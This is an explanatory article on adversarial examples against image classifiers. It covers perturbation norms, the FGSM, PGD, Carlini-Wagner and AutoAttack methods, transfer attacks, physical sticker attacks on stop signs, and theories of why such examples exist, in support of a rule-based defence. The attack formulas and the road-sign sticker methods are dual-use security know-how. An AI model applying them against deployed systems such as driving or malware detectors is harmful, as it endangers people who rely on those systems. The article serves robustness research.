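# Adversarial examples in deep neural networks and defences based on domain knowledge

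## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, corresponding to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet, the image-recognition network under attack, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

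GoogLeNet is a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical units. An algorithm adjusts the weights of the connections between units until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Such networks recognise faces, read road signs and screen files for malware, so mistakes that an outsider can cause at will are a security problem. Physical objects can cause these mistakes too. Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), recounts how researchers misled a face-recognition system with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with stickers. Research on the basic phenomenon continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces it with an image of a panda.

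One of the many proposed defences relies on domain knowledge, meaning rules known to hold among the classes. For example, every cat is an animal, so a picture that a network labels "cat" but not "animal" is suspect.

### Pixels, scores and the size of a change

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image, usually scaled so that they run from 0 to 1. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals measuring 28 by 28 pixels, is a list of 784 numbers. The classifier is a function $f$ that turns this list $x$ into one score for each of $c$ classes,

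$$f(x) = [f_1(x), \ldots, f_c(x)],$$

and where only one answer is allowed, the answer is the class with the highest score. The raw scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, are logits.

A perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first to get $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make: $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, with every pixel of $x'$ still between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of boiling the whole list of changes down to one size. Two norms dominate the literature:

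$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

If an image has three pixels with values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), an L-infinity budget of 0.04 lets the attacker change each value by up to 0.04, for example to (0.54, 0.16, 0.84). Changing any one value by 0.05 would exceed the budget, even if the other two stayed the same.

If the attacker instead has an L2 budget of 0.05, the image (0.53, 0.16, 0.80) is allowed, because √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. So is (0.55, 0.20, 0.80), which changes only the first pixel, by 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.04 is no longer allowed, because the L2 size of that change is √(3 × 0.04²), or about 0.069.

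The gap between the norms grows with the number of pixels. A change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, so readers need to know the norm to interpret a value of ε.

Neither norm measures what people notice, and some budgets in the literature allow visible changes. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an L-infinity change of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. They justified this by arguing that each MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The working standard is that the correct answer, as a person would judge it, should stay the same.

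### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker presents an adversarial example to a model after training has finished, without changing the model's weights. Security researchers call this evasion and distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. If the true class is $y$, the attacker needs only that the top-scoring class of $x'$ differs from $y$, and the easiest route usually leads to whichever class lies nearest. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, say "ostrich", and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label. (Security taxonomies such as the one Sotgiu follows call this choice "error-specific" and reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs. In work on images "targeted" nearly always refers to the label.)

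The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full access to the target model, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks that access and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack, training a substitute model on similar data, computing an adversarial example on it, and trying that example on the target. Sotgiu points out that an attacker with no knowledge at all is unlikely, since anyone attacking a classifier knows at least what task it performs and so has some idea of its training data.

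An attacker who knows the model may not know the defence around it. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in use, and many published defences seemed strong until someone tested them with an adaptive attack.

When a defence is built on rules, an attacker may also know those rules. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022), the main study of such a defence, sets up two attackers. The black-box attacker can query the model and train a substitute, but does not know about the defence or the rules. The white-box attacker knows everything and uses a knowledge-aware attack, which searches for a perturbation that also makes the predicted labels satisfy the rules.

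An attacker can also fall between those two cases, for example by having a stolen copy of the weights but not the list of rules, or by having no access to the weights but guessing the rule that cats are animals. Melacci and colleagues leave open how hard it would be for an attacker to infer the rules in practice. It is probably easy for a taxonomy of everyday objects, but it might not be for rules drawn from an engineer's private knowledge of an industrial plant.

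### The two papers of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers predate the popularity of deep networks. From 2004 onwards, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up weighted evidence. Two papers in 2013 showed that nonlinear classifiers were vulnerable too. The idea that they might be more robust had been gaining ground by the early 2010s, according to the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017).

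Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; the open copy dates from 2017), approached the problem from computer security. Their method changes an input by following the slope of the classifier's score downhill, from "malicious" towards "legitimate", while keeping the input within a fixed distance of its starting point. They first tried it on MNIST, with a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin) trained to tell 3s from 7s. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, or about six levels per pixel if spread evenly, on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier labelled an altered 3 as a 7 although it only weakly resembled one, and the paper does not claim that the change was invisible.

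The serious test was malware in PDF files. The detectors counted the keywords that describe a file's structure. Adding a keyword is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker was only allowed to add keywords, and the budget was the number added. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past the linear support vector machine almost every time. An attacker who had no access to the detector, and trained a substitute on just 100 files labelled by it, did only slightly worse.

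Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, because their output was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes and the attack had too little slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the attack worked on the networks as well. Mistaking a weak attack for a robust model has been a problem in evaluating defences ever since.

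Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and extended their study to deep networks. They looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a budget in advance. Their perturbations made AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, label every one of the randomly chosen images they displayed as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

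Their MNIST results show that these perturbations act very differently from ordinary noise. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified 1.54% of unaltered test digits. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than the perturbations, caused no errors on the same network. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The errors depend on the direction of the change, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

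Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples carry over between models. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks of the same design on each. Minimal perturbations computed on one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. When scaled up to a size of 0.1, the same perturbations fooled the other network 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise. The weakness is therefore not specific to one training run, and an attacker without access to the target may be able to use examples computed on another network. But these were small networks on an easy task, and the paper supports its claims about large image networks mainly with examples.

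### Clean and robust accuracy

Evaluating a classifier against adversarial examples requires two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still handles correctly when attacked within the perturbation budget. If the classifier can refuse to answer, refusing an altered input counts as handling it correctly. Its refusal rate on unaltered inputs must therefore be reported too, because a classifier that refused every input would have perfect robust accuracy.

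A network's accuracy can be far lower under attack than on clean inputs. A maxout network (a type of neural network current around 2014) that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST had a clean accuracy of about 99%. Under their quick one-step attack, with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, the same kind of network classified 10.6% of images correctly.

A robust accuracy figure applies only to one norm, one ε and the attacks tried. A better attack can only lower it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Because each figure covers only one ε, *Wild Patterns* plots accuracy against the size of the L2 perturbation. The curves for two classifiers can cross, since the one with slightly better clean accuracy may collapse at a smaller perturbation.

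### One label or several

Most research on adversarial examples concerns single-label classification, in which each input gets exactly one label. A multi-label classifier may assign several labels to one input, such as "cat" and "animal", or none. It usually has a separate output for each class and assigns the label when that output passes a cut-off. This design does not ensure that the outputs are consistent, so the output for "cat" can rise without a rise in the output for "animal".

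The network's outputs for "cat" and "animal" agree on the training data, because every cat in the data is also labelled an animal. Melacci and colleagues also add a penalty for breaking such rules, but it applies only to the training examples, so the outputs can still disagree on other inputs.

Suppose a multi-label classifier gives a photograph of a motorbike the scores motorbike 0.97, vehicle 0.95, cat 0.02 and animal 0.03 (the numbers are invented). An attacker who wants "cat" in place of "motorbike" searches for the perturbation that moves those two scores furthest, without considering the scores for "vehicle" and "animal". The output might then be motorbike 0.10, vehicle 0.90, cat 0.92 and animal 0.08, which breaks the rules that a cat is an animal and not a vehicle. An attack that only removes the labels from a picture of a cat can leave it in no class at all, which is also a contradiction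 if every picture must belong to one. A test based on such rules could reject these outputs.

The same check can work for a single-label classifier. The user wants and sees only the main classes, but the network also predicts auxiliary classes for checking rules. In one of the image collections that Melacci and colleagues used, the main classes are seven animals, including the albatross and the ostrich, and the auxiliary classes include "bird", "mammal" and "carnivore". An albatross relabelled as an ostrich is still a bird, so only rules about finer traits, such as flight, could detect the change.

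A perturbation aimed at one label can also change others, because a network's outputs share most of its layers. If the score for "animal" rises with the score for "cat", the contradiction disappears. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that noise meant to defeat one classifier may affect others even when their concepts are unrelated. Attackers can target several labels deliberately, too. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced general methods for targeted attacks on multi-label classifiers. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) compares nine attack algorithms for such classifiers and notes that dependencies among labels make the task harder than in the single-label setting.

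Melacci and colleagues first posted their paper in 2020 as *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, and the journal version's title turned the question into an assertion. It is still unsettled whether contradictions among predicted labels reliably indicate that someone has tampered with the input. Detection is hardest when the attacker also knows the rules and can search for a perturbation that produces consistent labels, such as one that makes the classifier label a motorbike as both a cat and an animal.

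## How attacks find the perturbation

A white-box attacker can find an adversarial example with the same mathematics that trained the network. Training scores each answer with a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training changes the weights $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input to make the loss large:

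$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

with pixel values limited as before. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss computed for the wrong label they have chosen.

Attackers use the gradient to find a perturbation because there are too many perturbations to try them all. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which also supplies gradients during training, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

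### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the slopes stayed the same throughout the permitted region, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget could raise the loss more. This is the case for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

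In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so one long step can miss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to force randomly chosen wrong labels on undefended networks, allowing any ε that worked. The one-step method succeeded 42% of the time on MNIST but only 2% of the time on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A version that took many small steps succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST and 99% on Inception v3.

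### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest permitted point. Under the L-infinity norm this means clipping each pixel separately.

An invented classifier with two pixels and two classes shows the difference. Let its margin, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class, be

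$$m(x) = 0.3 + 50(x_1 - 0.44)^2 - 4(x_2 - 0.60).$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, so raising the loss lowers the margin. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The attacker starts at (0.40, 0.60), where the margin is 0.38, and can change each pixel by at most 0.10.

At the starting point, brightening either pixel lowers the margin. FGSM therefore jumps to (0.50, 0.70). The second pixel has moved usefully, but the first has overshot its best value of 0.44, and the margin is still positive at 0.08. PGD with α = 0.05 does better:

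| Step | Direction (pixel 1, pixel 2) | Before projection | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up | (0.45, 0.65) | (0.45, 0.65) | 0.105 |
| 2 | down, up | (0.40, 0.70) | (0.40, 0.70) | −0.020 |
| 3 | up, up | (0.45, 0.75) | (0.45, 0.70) | −0.095 |

The label changes at the second step. The third step moves the second pixel outside the permitted range, and the projection returns it to 0.70. A fourth step would take the first pixel back to 0.40, and it would keep alternating between 0.40 and 0.45 without reaching 0.44. The step size therefore affects how strong the attack is.

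The starting point might also matter, since a search that only increases the loss can get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD.

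They also tested PGD on a network that they had made more robust by training it on adversarial examples. The network sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and the budget was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points. PGD is still widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

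### Logits instead of probabilities

Flat regions, which had stalled Biggio and colleagues' first attack on neural networks, also occur when a network is very confident. The network turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

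As $p_y$ approaches 1, the factor in front of every term approaches 0. If the true class leads a rival by 10 logits, the rival's probability is at most about 0.00005. If the lead is 1,000, the probability is too small to store as an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

Defensive distillation, a defence that looked very strong in 2016, trains a second network on the probabilities given by a first one. The defender divides the logits by a constant such as 100 during training but not afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that this raised the sum of the logits' absolute values from an average of 5.8 to 482. The success rate of earlier attacks fell from 95% to 0.5% on distilled networks, largely because their gradients had rounded to zero.

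Carlini and Wagner's own attack works on the logits directly. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

The function $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it falls to zero when the two are equal. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target's logit should exceed the others. For example, κ = 10 sets a margin of 10 logits. The weight $c$ balances the size of the perturbation against the change of label, and the attack finds a suitable value by repeated trials.

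The slope of $f$ does not vanish when the network is confident. Logits mostly change linearly with the image, whereas the loss can change exponentially, as *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out. The attack succeeded on every image Carlini and Wagner tried, with or without distillation. On MNIST, distillation raised the average L2 perturbation needed from 1.76 to only 2.2.

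PGD can also use the difference in logits as its objective, within a fixed perturbation budget. This attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 46.8%, about the same as ordinary PGD did, so the choice of objective matters little on a network whose gradients are informative.

### AutoAttack

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attack that tests it, and a badly chosen step size or loss makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them changes the predicted label.

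**APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. In the two-pixel example, halving the step would stop the jumping between 0.40 and 0.45.

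**Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. If $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \ldots$ are the logits in descending order, the loss for target $t$ is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}.$$

Suppose the logits are 12, 9, 4 and 2, with the true class first and the target second. The loss is −3/9, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. Carlini and Wagner's difference would grow from 3 to 300, which can again cause numerical problems in extreme cases.

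**FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the most damaging one within the budget. It approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. **Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made them useless. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help, judging by the network's output scores.

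Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models from published defences. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four of these models under each attack.

| Model | Originally reported | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10, second defence | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
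| CIFAR-10, third defence | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, fourth defence | 97.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |

APGD-CE barely affected the second defence, but the DLR loss broke it completely. On the third, FAB-T found no adversarial examples and Square Attack lowered accuracy the most. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure on 48 of the 49 models, by more than ten percentage points on 13 of them. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD held up fairly well on their own network, but testing with PGD could badly overstate the robustness of other networks.

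AutoAttack is a suite of attacks with no settings to choose, so it is easy to run and its results can be compared across models. This helped it become the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, had used it to score more than 120 models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, their suite of four attacks, only as a minimal test. It can show that a defence has failed, but a defence may score well just because these four attacks do not suit it. They had to change the suite for randomised classifiers, averaging 20 gradients at each step and leaving out the FAB attack, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label. With those changes, the robust accuracy of one such defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

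Defences that reject inputs are harder to test with AutoAttack, because its four attacks search only for a change of label and don't account for a separate check that might reject the input. AutoAttack can therefore return a perturbation that the defence rejects while missing another, within the same budget, that would get through. The DLR loss also assumes that there are at least four classes and that only one wins, which does not fit a multi-label classifier. Testing a rule-based defence therefore requires a knowledge-aware attack.

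### Transfer attacks

An attacker without access to the target's gradient can compute one on a substitute model. A small perturbation δ changes the target's loss by roughly

$$\delta \cdot \nabla_x L_{\text{target}} = \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial x_i}.$$

If δ comes from FGSM on the substitute, the change to each pixel helps the attack where the two models' slopes have the same sign and hinders it where the signs differ. If all the slopes are equally steep and the signs agree on 60% of the pixels, the perturbation has 60% − 40% = 20% of the effect of a white-box step. The signs of random noise on an MNIST digit would match those of the target's slopes on about 50% of the pixels, plus or minus two percentage points, so the noise would have almost no effect.

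Networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to have related gradients, and partial agreement is enough for an attack to transfer if the attacker can use a larger perturbation. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that minimal perturbations rarely transferred until scaled up. Carlini and Wagner used a high κ for a similar purpose, fooling a distilled network with examples that an undefended one misclassified with high confidence.

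The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the choice of substitute. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network from 87.3% to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when computed on a network with the same design but ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that the gradients of the source and target models became less correlated as the networks grew larger. A defence can therefore do well against transfer attacks simply because the substitute was a poor match for the target.

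### Stickers on stop signs

Every attack so far changes the pixel values directly. Someone who tampers with a road sign cannot do that, because the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles and a printer cannot reproduce every colour. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built these difficulties into the optimisation:

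$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, L\big(\theta,\, x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the changes to chosen patches of the sign, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. The last term averages the loss for the target label $y^*$ over many photographed and simulated views $x_i$ of the sign. $T_i$ adjusts the stickers to each view. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the attack on the whole sign and noted where the changes concentrated.

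The perturbation was a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, plainly visible but easy to mistake for graffiti. The researchers had trained the target classifier on 17 types of American road sign. It labelled the stickered sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, up to 40 feet away. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a smartphone camera on the car, and the classifier gave the wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It recognised the unaltered sign in every frame.

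This was a white-box attack, and the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand. With roughly random crops, the success rate against the same classifier averaged 70%. A car first has to find the sign in the scene, using an object detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the stickers would work on detectors, although Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version did. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists later attacks that used other means, including projected light, lasers and shadows.

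Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented in February 2025. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed the stickers on two public detectors that served as substitutes for the cars' own models. They then drove the cars past altered stop and speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, one of which used Eykholt and colleagues' method, hid the stop sign from the same car in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on a sunny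 rooftop car park, so they provide little evidence about other conditions.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the attacks' failures. Three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, still had it in memory a minute later and cleared it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work throughout the approach. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that the attacks fooled had it, while the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. Memory does help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one brief detection is enough.

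## Why small perturbations change the output

Researchers can reliably produce adversarial examples, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on why they exist. The explanation matters for a defence based on rules. If a perturbation moves an image into a region where the network has learned nothing, the predicted labels may contradict one another and reveal the attack. If it adds a pattern that is actually associated with the wrong class, the labels may be consistent with one another, so the defence may not detect the attack.

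### Small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$. FGSM moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

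where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, three per pixel. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single step on the 0-to-255 scale, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the difference between two logits, a shift of that size can lower a probability from 95% to 5%. With weights of equal size, random changes of ±1/255 would typically shift the score by only 0.015, which is consistent with noise having little effect.

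Many parts of a deep network are nearly linear because linear parts are easier to train, although the network as a whole is not linear. The most common of these parts is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit further along the sign direction, the logits followed nearly straight lines and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, so an attacker does not have to hit an exact point. Quirks of individual networks don't explain them, since a group of twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, still got 91.1% of digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole group.

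If networks behave like linear classifiers, different models trained on the same task should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models. When the maxout network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout network's agreement with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored reference points, was 54.3% when both were wrong.

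Linearity only partly explains adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. Carlini and Wagner's results on Inception v3 also fit the linear explanation poorly, since many small steps worked far better than one long one. A large number of inputs does not by itself make the shift large. If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, each with a quarter of the original weight, then $n$ is four times as large, $m$ is a quarter as large and the shift stays the same. The linear argument also takes the weights as given, so it does not explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see.

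### Brittle patterns that predict the class

Ilyas and colleagues answer that those patterns help the network get the right answer. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation:

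$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong one. For example, a faint texture might make certain pixels 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.01 darker in pictures of dogs. Training a classifier only for accuracy encourages it to use this texture, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.02 can reverse the pattern.

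To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class and computed a small perturbation (L2 budget 0.5) that made the network predict it.
3. They relabelled the altered image with the target class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might now carry the label "cat".
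4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

In one version they picked the target class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every dog got the same wrong label. They repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the clean accuracy of the new networks in percent.

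| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little of the accuracy in the random version may come from visible patterns that the perturbations strengthen. That cannot explain the "next class" result, because a network that had learned from the visible content would have got almost every test image wrong. The perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in unaltered images of the target class.

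In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the brittle patterns from the training data. They started with a network made robust by training on adversarial examples. For each CIFAR-10 image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activity in the robust network's last hidden layer. The new images thus mainly contained features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them gave a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 48.2% at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the data, although the robust network reached a far higher robust accuracy of 82.5%.

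Shared features could also explain transfer attacks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the "next class" images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

The main difficulty is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify real images. Non-robust features may also be less general than the accuracy figures suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether a network can learn good representations from these features alone. According to a summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), they work when the network trains on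 labels but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and in transfer to other tasks.

### The geometry of many dimensions

Another line of argument blames the space of possible images, whatever the classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, start with points on a sphere of radius 1. On an ordinary sphere, one hemisphere together with everything within 0.05 of it covers 52.5% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it covers at least 98.7%. For $n$ dimensions and a distance ε, the share is at least

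$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Any other region that covers half the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere does when both are expanded by the same distance. Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of the sphere "cat". The rest covers at least half, so the points labelled "cat" that lie more than 0.05 from any point with a different label make up at most 1.3% of the sphere. If real cat pictures were spread evenly over the sphere, at least 98.7% would either be misclassified already or have an adversarial example within 0.05.

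Real pictures are not spread evenly, so the theorem multiplies the 1.3% by the highest density of cat pictures relative to an even spread. In this example, the theorem guarantees nothing once that relative density exceeds about 74. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which lie in a cube. Their result holds for L2 perturbations but is very weak for the L-infinity norm, at least when the class takes up a sizeable share of the cube.

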